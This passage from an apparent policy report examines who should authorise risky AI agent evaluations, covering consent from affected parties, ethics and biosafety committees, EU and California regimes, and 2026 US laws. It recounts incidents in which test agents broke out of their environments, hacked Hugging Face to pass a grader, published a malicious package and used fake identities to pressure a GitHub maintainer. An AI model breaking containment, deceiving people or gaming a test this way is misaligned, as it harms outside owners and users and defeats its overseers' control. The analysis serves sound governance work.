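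Setting dates for the test lets the owner's security staff tell it from a real attack and stops an old permission from covering a newer, more capable model. Each side names an emergency contact who can halt the test at any hour, but that person may be too slow to stop an agent. Cohen and colleagues put the Hugging Face intrusion at about 17,000 actions in under two days, so a contact who took an hour to respond would have been too late to stop about 350 of them. The terms on data should specify what the agent may open and copy. Because the transcripts may contain everything the agent saw, the terms should also specify who may read them afterwards and when the evaluator will delete them.

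Testing a system hosted on a cloud service needs the provider's consent as well as the customer's, because the customer does not own the machines it runs on. The customer can permit attacks on its own application, but not on the provider's systems or on those of other customers who share them. Large cloud providers publish rules on what customers may test without asking, and usually want to approve anything disruptive. An evaluator should check that these rules cover autonomous agents, since the provider may have written them for human testers and simple scanning tools.

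None of this helps if the environment does not match the paperwork. The usual terms rely on the environment behaving as both parties expect, as noted in the SC Media commentary, but Irregular's environment did not.

### Vulnerability disclosure policies

Some organisations give outsiders permission in advance by publishing a vulnerability disclosure policy, which explains how they may look for security flaws in the organisation's systems and report them. In a typical policy, the organisation lists the systems that researchers may test and rules out harmful methods. It also asks researchers to avoid other people's data, stop once they have shown that a flaw exists, and report the flaw promptly. In return, it usually promises not to take legal action against anyone who follows the rules.

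An autonomous agent will rarely meet those conditions. The permission is for research that helps the owner, but OpenAI's agents were looking for a way to pass a test, and they used the flaws they found instead of reporting them. Policies also commonly restrict automated tools and forbid deceiving staff. When access is accidental, nobody has read the policy or decided to follow it. An evaluator could deliberately rely on such a policy by picking an organisation that allows autonomous tools, limiting the agent to the listed systems, and having a person check and send each report. Even then, the permission would cover only that organisation's own systems.

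Official protection for researchers has similar limits. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2022) told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. The definition, reprinted by Legal News, covers accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the findings mainly to improve security. *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (Crowell & Moring, 2022) said this gave penetration testers welcome clarity, but *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* (Mondaq) notes that it does not affect civil claims. The policy would also be a poor fit for a break-in meant to get past a grading program.

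Portugal has gone further by accepting that good-faith work may sometimes happen without explicit permission or exceed its planned scope. Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK '26* (2026) lists some of the conditions. Researchers may act only to find vulnerabilities, must report them immediately, must not install malware, and must delete any data within 10 days of the owner fixing the problem. Even these terms would not have covered Mythos 5's malicious package on PyPI. The UK has no such defence yet, though campaigners have proposed one. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reports that the government announced in May 2026 that it would reform the 1990 Act through that bill.

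### Consent from people, as well as owners

A system's owner can agree to an intrusion but not to all of its possible consequences. GitHub could have let AISI's agents open test accounts, but it could not have agreed to the deception on the maintainer's behalf. The company whose database Opus 4.7 entered could have permitted the attack, but the people whose records it held would still have had an interest in who read them. The law already protects that interest separately. HSF Kramer notes that under UK and EU data-protection rules, accidental access to personal data can count as a breach even without a human attacker, and the organisation holding the data remains responsible for keeping it secure.

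Public pages raise the same issue. The Philadelphia police invite anyone to send tips about a murder, but that invitation doesn't permit invented tips. So the evaluator has to ask who controls the system, who will receive what the agent sends, and whose information the agent might see. These may be three different people.

There are four ways to involve them, and they are not equally strong.

| Form | When it can work | When it fails |
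|---|---|---|
| Prior consent | The evaluator can identify the party beforehand and explain what the agent might do | The agent reaches someone nobody predicted, or knowing about the test would spoil it |
| Notice with a right to refuse | A small, known group has time to read the notice and an easy way to say no | People miss the notice, or the evaluator treats silence as agreement |
| Consent by a representative | The representative really has authority over the interest at stake, as an employer has over work accounts | The representative benefits from the test, or the interest is private to the person |
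| Later disclosure | Advance warning would defeat the purpose, the effect is slight and reversible, and the system's owner has agreed | The harm is already done, or the evaluator never learns who was affected |

Evaluators need consent before a test enters a computer system, either from the person who controls access or from someone with authority to act for them. Giving notice is not enough, and disclosing the access afterwards does not authorise it retroactively. An ethics committee cannot consent on a system owner's behalf, even if it can waive a research participant's consent. Notice may be reasonable for lesser effects, such as telling a company's staff that some messages next month will come from a test and letting them opt out.

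Later disclosure is the weakest form because the affected party can no longer refuse. An evaluator who plans from the start to rely on it has decided not to ask for permission. When access was unplanned, however, no other form is available, so the evaluator still owes the affected party disclosure. It may be the only way that party finds out, as it was for two organisations in Anthropic's cases.

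### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent can break into an online retailer's systems and reach its order database. The retailer agrees to the test. Its website runs on a shared cloud service, and its software uses packages from a public registry like PyPI. The agent's safeguards against hacking will be off.

The test is in tier 4, so an outside body must approve it. The model's developer must also agree to remove the safeguards. Neither gives permission to touch anyone's system, so permission is also needed from the following parties.

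| Party | Permission needed | What to simulate instead |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer | Written consent from someone entitled to control access, naming the evaluator, the agent, the targets and the dates | A copy of any system too important to risk |
| The cloud provider | Its standing rules if they clearly cover the test, or its written consent | The provider's own control systems |
| Other customers of the cloud service | Each customer's own consent, which is impractical | Neighbouring accounts that the evaluator owns |
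| The registry's operator | Consent before the agent publishes or changes anything | A private copy of the registry, filled in advance |
| People who install packages from the registry | Each person's own consent, which is impossible because nobody knows who they will be | Test machines that install from the private copy |
| The retailer's staff | The retailer's consent for work accounts, and each person's own agreement before the agent tries to deceive them | Invented employees with their own mailboxes |
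| The retailer's customers | Their own agreement before the agent reads or copies their records | Invented orders and addresses |

Once the evaluator has made these substitutions, only the retailer and the cloud provider still need to give permission. If the provider refuses, the evaluator can rebuild the website on its own machines. The test then drops to tier 2 because it has no route left to a live system.

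The registry needs the most care. Its operator could agree to host a test package, but not on behalf of everyone who might install it. Keeping the test short would not protect those people, as Mythos 5's package showed. The evaluator also has to disconnect its private copy of the registry from the internet after filling it, or the model could get out through it, as with OpenAI's package service.

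This makes the test less informative, because it would not show whether the registry's real operators would have caught the package or how a busy employee would respond to a convincing message. The evaluator could study employees' responses with volunteers. It could study whether the operators catch the package only if they helped design a test in which ordinary users could not download it.

### A safe harbour for evaluators

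People who test AI models for flaws can face legal threats. Some researchers want to protect them with a safe harbour, a promise or law that shields people who follow certain conditions. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports broad support for the idea among speakers at an October 2024 workshop. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, warned that existing protections for security testing might not cover research into bias, discrimination or harmful output. Others said that researchers in software security have clearer rules on reporting flaws and better legal protection than those in AI.

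There is a good case for developers promising not to sue researchers who probe their models in good faith, or not to close their accounts. Independent testers find problems that a developer may miss or prefer not to publicise, and a developer's terms of use can forbid the probing needed to find them. A developer that makes such a promise gives up its own rights.

A developer has no right to authorise access to anyone else's computer. If a protected researcher's agent leaves the model's test environment and enters a hospital's network, the hospital has made no promise to the researcher and can still bring any legal claim it has.

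If a legislature wrote a broader safe harbour that also limited outsiders' claims, it would take rights away from people who had no part in the test and remove one of the stronger reasons for evaluators to contain their agents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in the Associated Press report on legal accountability, told lawmakers that he opposed the "liability exemption" he said AI laboratories were asking for. A statute could protect evaluators without such an exemption by shielding good-faith testing of a model from claims by its developer, provided evaluators keep the agent away from systems whose owners have not agreed.

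## Authorisation by the developer, the evaluator or an ethics committee

Tier 1 and tier 2 evaluations need approval only from within the evaluator's organisation, while tiers 3 and 4 need approval from a body outside both the evaluator and the developer. Three existing bodies could authorise evaluations: the developer's executives or safety committee, an outside evaluator that approves its own environment, and the kind of ethics committee that reviews research on people. None of them was designed to protect third parties from an AI agent. The comparison below is a rough judgement, especially on speed.

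| | Developer's executive or safety committee | Outside evaluator | University ethics committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Low, since the company wants the test | Independent of the developer, but judging its own environment | Separate from the research team, though the university appoints it |
| Expertise | Knows the model and the company's network | Knows testing, but may not know a new model | Knows consent and privacy, rarely network security |
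| Speed | Hours or days | Hours or days | Days for simple cases, weeks for a full meeting |
| Power to refuse | Depends on whether senior executives can overrule it | Can decline to run the test | Binding in the US for research under federal rules, only advisory in some other places |
| Duty to outsiders | Little beyond the general law | Little, unless a contract or public mandate adds one | Mainly to research participants |

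### Approval inside the developer

Executives know the model, can question the people who run the network, and have the authority to stop a run. Raftari proposes that before an agent can affect an outside system, a named person or role should approve its scope and know how the evaluator observes it. That person should also have a practical way to stop the agent, and should accept responsibility for investigating and repairing any harm. The developer would appoint a programme owner, and the evaluator would appoint an environment owner. A security lead would have authority to stop the run, and an incident lead would handle the response.

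Developers have published nothing so specific about evaluations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a Safety Advisory Group that advises the company on whether a model's remaining risks are acceptable. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main policy on severe risks, the chief executive or a delegate makes the decision, and a board committee can overrule them. These arrangements are for very large risks, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A break-in at one company would usually do far less harm, and the governance framework names nobody who must approve an individual evaluation.

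OpenAI's proposals for training are firmer. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run continues in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. Several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review the documents, and any one of them could veto the run, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). Managers responsible for the run would also answer for its safety in their performance reviews. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment. One recommendation is for a kind of evaluation in which partly trained models attack OpenAI's own sandboxes, "subject to a safety analysis."

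OpenAI (2026) promised in August to review how it assesses requests to open internet access or lower safeguards for tests by outside evaluators, but did not say who decides. Anthropic now expects hacking tests to run offline by default. When a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator will work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope, but Anthropic doesn't name an approver either. Google has published less, and Raftari found no public technical report on the Gemini incidents. All three companies may have internal rules, but these documents don't identify who would accept a risk to third parties.

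Executives do stop work after something goes wrong. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused reinforcement-learning training for deployment for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. In July, OpenAI said it would take its completed review of the incident to the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee.

Routine approval before a run is harder to do well. In spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks. Its human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer. These reviews checked training quality rather than risk to outsiders, but anyone approving evaluations at the same company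 would face similar pressure.

Raftari calls the result "nominal approval," in which a person routinely confirms recommendations without examining them. A developer can test for this by adding proposals that break the rules to the queue, without telling the reviewers, and counting how many they reject. Few other checks on an internal committee take so little effort, and the developer could publish the results.

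Even a diligent executive works for the company, though. Raftari describes outside organisations as "stakeholders in response, not implied participants in the test," which fairly describes their position under internal approval. The evaluator has to tell them about harm, but nobody represents them when the company decides to accept the risk. This arrangement is reasonable for tiers 1 and 2, where agents should have no means of acting on outsiders.

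### An evaluator that approves its own environment

Outside evaluators exist partly so that developers do not judge their own models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes assessments in which outsiders choose their own methods. It regards independent judgement as a mark of good assessment, but acknowledges that few organisations can do this work and that technical standards do not yet exist.

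This independence protects the findings but does little to protect third parties, because an evaluator that picks its own methods usually also decides how to build the environment. AISI and Irregular both ran their own environments. AISI was a public body with no model to sell, and its staff knew a lot about hacking tests, but it still relied on an outdated judgement about internet access. Evaluators have their own reasons to go ahead, including deadlines, the wish for realistic results and confidence in their own engineering.

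The developer can act as a second check because it controls access to unreleased models. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to its new practices. This check could catch a careless evaluator, but the developer usually wants the test too. It also has no such control over a model whose weights anyone can download. Two approvers can also each assume that the other has checked, as happened with Irregular. To address this, Raftari proposes that the owners on both sides sign the case for the run and test the stated boundary themselves.

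In November 2026 OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to its internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They will assess areas such as monitoring and alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend), and METR's two assessments will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. ITPro does not report that they can approve or refuse runs. If they could, an organisation such as METR would be badly placed to investigate an incident in a run it had approved.

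### How a US institutional review board works

An institutional review board, or IRB, is a committee that must approve research on people before it begins. US universities have them mainly because of the Common Rule, the federal regulations for human-subjects research that government agencies conduct or fund. A board has at least five members, including at least one with a scientific background, one with a non-scientific background, and one with no other connection to the institution. Members with a conflict of interest cannot take part in a decision. The board can invite outside experts, but they do not vote.

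University officials cannot approve a study that the board has rejected, though they can block one it has approved. The board can also suspend a study that departs from its plan or causes unexpected serious harm. In simpler cases, an experienced member can approve a study without a full meeting, but only the full board can reject one.

These powers apply only if the work counts as research with human subjects. Research means a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and can include testing and evaluation. A human subject is a living person *about whom* the researcher obtains information by intervening or interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses.

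The words "about whom" exclude many people whom an agent might affect. Suppose an evaluator tests whether an agent will send a police officer a false tip, and lets the tip go through. The evaluator learns something about the agent and nothing about the officer, so a board could reasonably conclude that there is no human subject. If the evaluator also recorded how the officer responded, the officer would probably become one, even though the tip would waste the same amount of police time.

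When there are human subjects, the board weighs the risks against the expected benefits. Risk is minimal if the likelihood and size of the harm are no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. The board can waive consent only if:

- the risk to subjects is minimal;
- the research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver;
- any use of identifiable private information is necessary in that form;
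- the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare; and
- the subjects receive relevant information afterwards where appropriate.

A test of whether an agent can deceive office workers might meet these conditions if the messages were harmless and the researchers explained the test afterwards. Even with the waiver, the researchers would need the system owner's permission.

Privately funded company research often falls outside the Common Rule. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to test whether the emotional tone of what they saw affected what they wrote. Cornell University researchers worked on the resulting paper, but Cornell's review board decided that the project was outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. However, the Food and Drug Administration has its own rules for clinical trials, and Maryland applies the federal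 standard to human-subjects research whoever pays for it. A company can also volunteer for review by a commercial board, which depends on its clients' fees for income.

If a federally funded university had run OpenAI's ExploitGym test, its ethics board would probably have returned the application without reviewing the risk to Hugging Face. The plan was for software to attack simulated machines, and these boards review research on living people, which excludes both servers and the companies that own them.

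### The Menlo Report

Computer-security researchers had seen this gap well before AI agents existed. For example, their studies of networks of hijacked computers could disrupt thousands of strangers' machines without collecting information about anyone. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security published the Menlo Report, a set of ethical principles for research on information and communication technology.

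The Menlo Report takes three principles from the Belmont Report of 1979, the document behind US research ethics: respect for persons, beneficence (avoiding harm and weighing it against benefits) and justice. It adds a fourth, respect for law and the public interest, which calls on researchers to check the relevant law, be open about their methods and accept responsibility for their actions. It also extends respect for persons to people affected by the research who are not its targets. Researchers should identify everyone with a stake in the work, including organisations and network operators, and plan how to limit any harm that occurs.

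This analysis would have identified GitHub and its maintainers as stakeholders in AISI's July test as soon as AISI decided to leave internet access open. It would also have prompted AISI to ask what an agent might do to them, whether or not anyone planned to study them. The Menlo Report's weakness is that it is guidance, which no board has to apply. Security conferences refer authors to it when papers are submitted, after the experiment is over.

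### Flawed patches for Linux

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could slip security flaws into Linux, the open-source operating system that runs most of the world's servers. They looked for places in the code where a small, apparently useful change would complete a dangerous flaw. They emailed such changes, called patches, to the maintainers under false names. If a maintainer approved one, the researchers planned to reveal the flaw at once and supply a correct patch, so that the bad code would never reach users.

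Linux developers later traced five patches to two invented identities. One patch was an ordinary fix that the researchers had sent from the wrong account. Another was valid because its intended flaw did not work. The other three contained real flaws. The maintainers accepted none of these three, though not always because they had spotted the flaw.

The researchers did not think they were studying people, so they did not apply to the university's IRB before the experiment. After others objected to the paper late in 2020, the researchers went to the board, which determined that the work was not human-subjects research. That may have been a defensible reading of the definition, since the stated subject was the process for reviewing patches. But maintainers carry out that process, and the researchers had deceived them and used their time.

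The dispute became much worse in April 2021, when a member of the same group sent more poor patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, believed they were another experiment, although the sender said they came from a new analysis tool. He announced that he would reject contributions from the university and began removing earlier ones. Developers then reviewed 435 past contributions from Minnesota and found that 349 were correct, 39 needed repair, and most of the rest were already fixed or obsolete. The university suspended the line of research, and the researchers apologised and withdrew the paper, which a leading security conference had accepted.

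The flawed patches did no known damage to Linux, but re-examining 435 contributions took a lot of work from people who had not agreed to the test. The Linux project has identifiable leaders, and the researchers could have asked one of them to agree to the test in confidence, without warning the maintainers who would review the patches. The project now tells researchers in its documentation to get developers' explicit agreement before experimenting on their behaviour.

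AISI's Mythos 5 agent used invented identities to pressure a GitHub maintainer to accept malicious code. An evaluator who planned this as a test would in effect repeat the Minnesota study, and an IRB might again find that no human subjects were involved.

### AI-written comments on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich studied whether AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments through accounts presented as human. Some comments included false claims of personal experience, such as being a survivor of sexual assault or a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement.

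The study compared three kinds of comment. The first used only the text of the post. The second was personalised using another model's guesses about the poster's age, sex, politics and other traits, based on their posting history. The third came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. In the researchers' draft, these earned deltas about 17%, 18% and 9% of the time respectively, compared with roughly 3% for human commenters. The study never went through peer review, so these figures are provisional.

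In this case, an ethics committee considered the plan in advance and saw the main problems. It told the researchers that the project was exceptionally challenging and that they should justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. But the committee's assessment was advisory. Although the forum banned undisclosed AI content, the researchers went ahead without telling the members, because disclosure would have spoiled the experiment. According to the moderators, they also switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee. A researcher read every comment before it was posted, but this human review of each action did not prevent the problems either.

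The researchers told the moderators in March 2025, after they finished collecting data, and the moderators told the members in April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level." The university warned the lead researcher but at first defended the value of the findings and considered the risk small. The researchers later agreed not to publish. The university's committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

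The two committees failed for different reasons. Minnesota's considered the work only after the experiment, and treated it as outside its remit. Zurich's recognised the problem but could not enforce its advice. Including a member of the affected community would have helped both committees. A Linux maintainer would have explained the burden false patches impose, and a forum moderator would have said that the rules already prohibited the study, although a moderator with only an advisory vote would not have stopped the Zurich researchers.

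Consulting the community might also have led to a better design. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion using posts from the same forum without placing AI comments in it. Such a test is less realistic, but it does not mislead forum members into arguing with an AI posing as a person.

### Biosafety committees as a model

In biology, institutional biosafety committees consider harm that could spread beyond the laboratory. A US institution must have one if it receives money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. The committee must have at least five members, including at least two who have no other tie to the institution and who represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. The rules then apply to all work of this kind at the institution, including privately funded projects, which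 the Common Rule does not automatically cover.

The approval an experiment needs depends on its risk. The riskiest experiments need permission from both the NIH and the local committee. Many others need the committee's approval before they start, some can begin as soon as the researcher notifies the committee, and the lowest-risk work is exempt. Researchers also match the organism and procedure to one of four containment levels, which range from an ordinary bench to a sealed laboratory where staff may wear air-supplied suits. The NIH began revising its biosafety policy in 2025, so the details may change.

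The biosafety committee model suits AI evaluations better than an IRB does in one respect. A biosafety committee's job is to protect people outside the laboratory, so it can consider a risk without first identifying a research subject. An equivalent committee for AI could have examined OpenAI's package service as a possible route out, much as a biosafety committee examines air filters and waste.

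The comparison is weaker in other respects. Biologists usually know a good deal about an organism before they assign it a containment level, whereas evaluators often run a test to find out what a new model can do. Unlike an organism, a model can also examine its surroundings and search for flaws in its containment, so a level that has held for one model may not hold for the next. Biosafety levels also rest on decades of shared engineering practice, while AISI's grades of isolation are recent.

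People who live near a laboratory share a recognisable interest, and two of them can represent it tolerably well. The 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's package could have been anywhere, so an AI committee would have to choose members for the kind of harm they understand rather than where they live. Members might include somebody who runs a package registry, maintains open-source software or handles public enquiries for a city.

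### Making a committee fast and competent

Developers have good reason to doubt that an ordinary ethics committee could review a hacking test. Many committees hold full meetings about once a month, and a member trained in medicine or sociology may not recognise an indirect route to the internet. A committee that cannot judge the containment will either accept whatever the engineers tell it or ask for paperwork that does not make the test safer.

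Expertise alone did not prevent this year's incidents, though. OpenAI, Anthropic, Irregular and AISI all employ network security experts, but they missed a warning sign, an open connection and an outdated assumption. An informed outsider with time to ask questions might have caught these. A specialist panel would need both security experts and informed outsiders. Two or three security engineers from outside the test could examine the environment, while the other members consider the people an agent might reach.

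Universities have tried something similar for harms that IRBs leave out. Under federal rules, an IRB should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy, among the risks it weighs. Stanford created an Ethics and Society Review board to consider wider social harm, and researchers had to complete its process before they received certain AI grants. Bernstein and colleagues (2021) reported on its first 41 proposals. In their survey, 58% of the researchers said that the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to use it again. These results suggest that researchers may accept a specialist panel, but they are self-reported and come from grant applications, where a few weeks' delay matters less than it does before a model's release.

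Standing approvals would remove much of the delay. A panel could give one approval for a series of runs with a particular model, environment, network connection and set of safeguards. The approval would end on a fixed date, or earlier if any of these changed. Letting it carry over to a new model would repeat AISI's mistake over internet access. The evaluator would still check before each evaluation that the environment matched the approval, as Anthropic now asks its partners to do.

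New cases could go to two on-call panel members, one responsible for security and one for the interests of third parties. They could approve a tier 3 run within a day or two if they agreed, and would send it to the full panel if either objected. A single member could therefore delay a test, as in expedited review by a US institutional review board. This seems right when the people at risk have no other say in the decision. Tier 4 evaluations would always go to the full panel.

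Outside members need enough power to affect the panel's decisions. One outsider among ten employees can be outvoted every time, and may have signed an agreement that forbids discussing the vote afterwards. For tier 3 and 4 runs, members with no tie to the evaluator or developer should form a majority, and no executive should be able to overturn a refusal, just as university officials cannot overturn an IRB's. The panel could publish its refusals and dissents after removing anything that would help an attacker. Members would need to be paid for their time, preferably from a common fund that several developers pay into, so that no single applicant can replace a panel that turns it down.

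## Authorisation by a government or an accredited body

A specialist panel can refuse a test only if the evaluator has agreed to accept its decisions. A developer could avoid those decisions by leaving the scheme or never joining it. A government can bind unwilling developers, or give a private body the legal authority to do so. The American AI laws and bills of 2026 use this power almost entirely for purposes other than deciding whether a test may start.

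### Run approval, accreditation and release control

Proposals often fail to distinguish between three powers that public authorities could hold. Under run approval, an authority examines a planned evaluation, including its model, environment and scope, and decides whether it may begin. Under accreditation, the authority decides who is competent and independent enough to conduct or audit evaluations. Under release control, it decides whether a developer may offer a model to customers or must withdraw it.

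OpenAI's ExploitGym test shows how much the difference matters. Run approval would have given an outsider a chance to ask about the package service before the agents started. Accreditation would have shown whether OpenAI's auditors were qualified, but that would have helped only if the auditors looked at the package service. Release control would have come too late, because the agents broke into Hugging Face during a test and one of the two models was an unreleased internal model.

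Release control could increase the risk to third parties if the law doesn't also regulate how evaluators conduct their tests. If a regulator requires evidence of a model's hacking ability before release, the developer has to run more hacking tests, probably against a deadline.

Three existing schemes come close to run approval. They cover AI systems tested on people, attacks on live bank systems, and cars without drivers.

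### Real-world tests under the EU AI Act

Articles 60 and 61 of the EU's AI Act set the conditions for testing some high-risk AI systems outside a laboratory before they go on sale. The Act lists the uses that count as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or plans to market it, applies to run the test.

The provider writes a testing plan and submits it to the market surveillance authority, the national office that enforces the Act, in the country where the test will take place. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The provider must also register the test, have an office or legal representative in the EU, and assign qualified people to oversee it. The system's predictions, recommendations and decisions must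 be ones that can be reversed or disregarded. A test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why.

Under Article 61, participants must give informed consent before the test. The provider tells them the purpose and length of the test, any inconvenience they may face, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and have their personal data deleted. Police tests don't need consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but then the test must not affect the subjects negatively.

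The authority can inspect a test without warning. It can also order changes to the test, suspend it or end it after a serious incident or if the provider breaks the conditions. The provider remains liable for any damage, even though the authority approved the test.

Articles 60 and 61 appear to have applied since August 2, 2026, the Act's general starting date. The National Law Review reports that an amending law, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. The two articles are in a different chapter from those duties, and the delay does not seem to apply to them.

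This scheme would not have covered the hacking tests of 2026. A general test of hacking ability is not one of the listed uses, and the Act's consent rules protect people who participate in a test, which the GitHub maintainer and Hugging Face did not do. The 30-day limit would also be a poor model for tier 3 and 4 evaluations. A deadline is useful, but if silence counts as approval, outsiders bear a risk because an office was too busy to review the application. An unanswered application should instead go to a second reviewer.

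### Attacks on live financial systems

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires certain financial firms to let skilled testers attack their live systems using the methods of criminals or foreign states that might plausibly target those firms. Only a small control team inside the firm knows about the test, so the firm also learns whether its ordinary security staff notice the attack.

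The financial authority selects firms whose failure would matter to the wider financial system and requires them to hold a test, normally at least every three years. The firm proposes which critical services and underlying systems to include, and the authority must approve this scope. The testers study likely attackers and write an attack plan, which also needs approval. The attack lasts at least 12 weeks.

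The firm must show how it will control the risks to data, to its services and to other companies. Outside testers need proven expertise, a certificate or a formal code of conduct, and insurance that covers their misconduct and negligence. The largest banks cannot use their own staff as testers. The insurance requirement would be worth copying for AI evaluations, because an insurer has its own reason to ask whether a test environment is offline.

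The firm controls the systems under attack, but the law compels it to agree to the test. Its contracts with technology suppliers for important services must require the suppliers to cooperate. If including a supplier could harm the supplier's other customers, several firms can arrange a joint test through that supplier instead. The firm's customers and most of its employees are not asked for their consent.

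The head of the control team can suspend the attack if it threatens data, equipment or services at the firm or elsewhere. The authority can refuse to certify that the test followed the rules, though it has no licence to revoke. The certificate allows authorities in other EU countries to accept the test, so a firm that operates in several of them does not have to repeat it.

DORA shows that officials can approve a live hacking test in detail. This works because the target is known beforehand and its owner helps to plan the attack. An evaluator could copy this approach for a tier 4 test such as the one on the online retailer, but could not have used a scope document to get consent from a company that an agent chose by itself. Preparation alone can also take months, which a bank can accept because it is tested only every three years, but this is too slow for a developer with a new model every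 few months.

### Driverless cars in California

California's rules for self-driving cars separate testing from release more clearly than the AI bills do. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues manufacturers separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and use by the public. A company with a testing permit must apply again before it can offer the cars as a service.

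Under the rules in force in 2023, a manufacturer that wanted to test cars without a driver had to certify that it had already tested them under controlled conditions. It also had to describe the roads and conditions the cars could handle, keep a communication link to a remote operator, give police and firefighters a plan for dealing with the cars, and have insurance or other security of $5 million. The permit covered a programme of tests for up to two years, so the DMV did not approve individual trips.

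Other road users did not consent, and realistically could not have. The manufacturer had to notify the local authorities where it planned to test, but a city could not refuse. The state decided on everyone's behalf, using its power to regulate who may drive on public roads.

The DMV used its power to withdraw permission after an accident in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On October 24 the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public use. It found that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with safety drivers.

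The dispute over what Cruise disclosed is the most relevant part. The DMV said Cruise had first shown it footage that ended before the dragging, and that the agency had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Investigators hired by Cruise later concluded that its staff had tried to show the full video, that connection problems may have interfered, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. A regulator that depends on the permit holder for evidence can easily miss the most important part of an incident.

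California's DMV stopped the driverless tests 22 days after the accident without having to prove a crime. No authority has a comparable power over AI evaluations. A permit for an AI test would not replace the consent of a computer's owner, because no government controls access to private computers on the internet as California controls access to its roads.

### The new laws and bills

The table places this year's American measures under the power that each confers.

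| Measure | Power it confers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Accreditation, which developers are free to ignore | Signed September 9; state criteria due by January 1, 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Accreditation, through a register of auditors | Signed September 9; registration compulsory from January 1, 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | None of the three: compulsory audits, by auditors the state does not license | Signed July 6; in force January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 |
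| Executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary access before release, without a veto | In force |
| White House accord | None of the three: companies promise to use outside auditors | Signed September 29; voluntary |
| Senator Warner's July proposals | Government testing before release | Proposed |
| Senate AI Safety Board bill | 45 days of access before release | Proposed |
| FRONTIER Act, in the House | Accreditation, plus emergency control of development, use and release | In committee; under revision |
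| AI Kill Switch Act, in the House | Emergency shutdown | Proposed |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Accreditation, plus release control through a court | Private draft |

None of them appears to require an official body to approve a particular run. Most would leave the decision to start a test with whoever held it in July.

California has gone furthest on accreditation. Under the final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. These organisations may take payment from the companies they assess, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending designations, taking account of conflicts of interest, false statements and lapses in cybersecurity. An evaluator whose agents escaped could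 plausibly lose its designation for a cybersecurity lapse, but the law would not stop it from running more tests. Developers do not have to hire a designated organisation. An earlier version of the bill, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have created a state commission to write safety standards, but the final law does not.

AB 1405 is stricter about who may work as an auditor. According to the legislature's summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering, and the state can remove auditors who break the rules. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. Earlier versions would also have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards. SB 813 defines a covered audit as a check on the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law.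 A test of a model's hacking ability would probably not count under that definition, so an evaluator could run one without registering.

Illinois's AI safety law requires an independent auditor to check each year whether large developers have complied with the law and whether their internal controls work (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The audit covers a developer's plans for catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer with excellent plans for such incidents could still carelessly run a test against a website whose name it had not checked.

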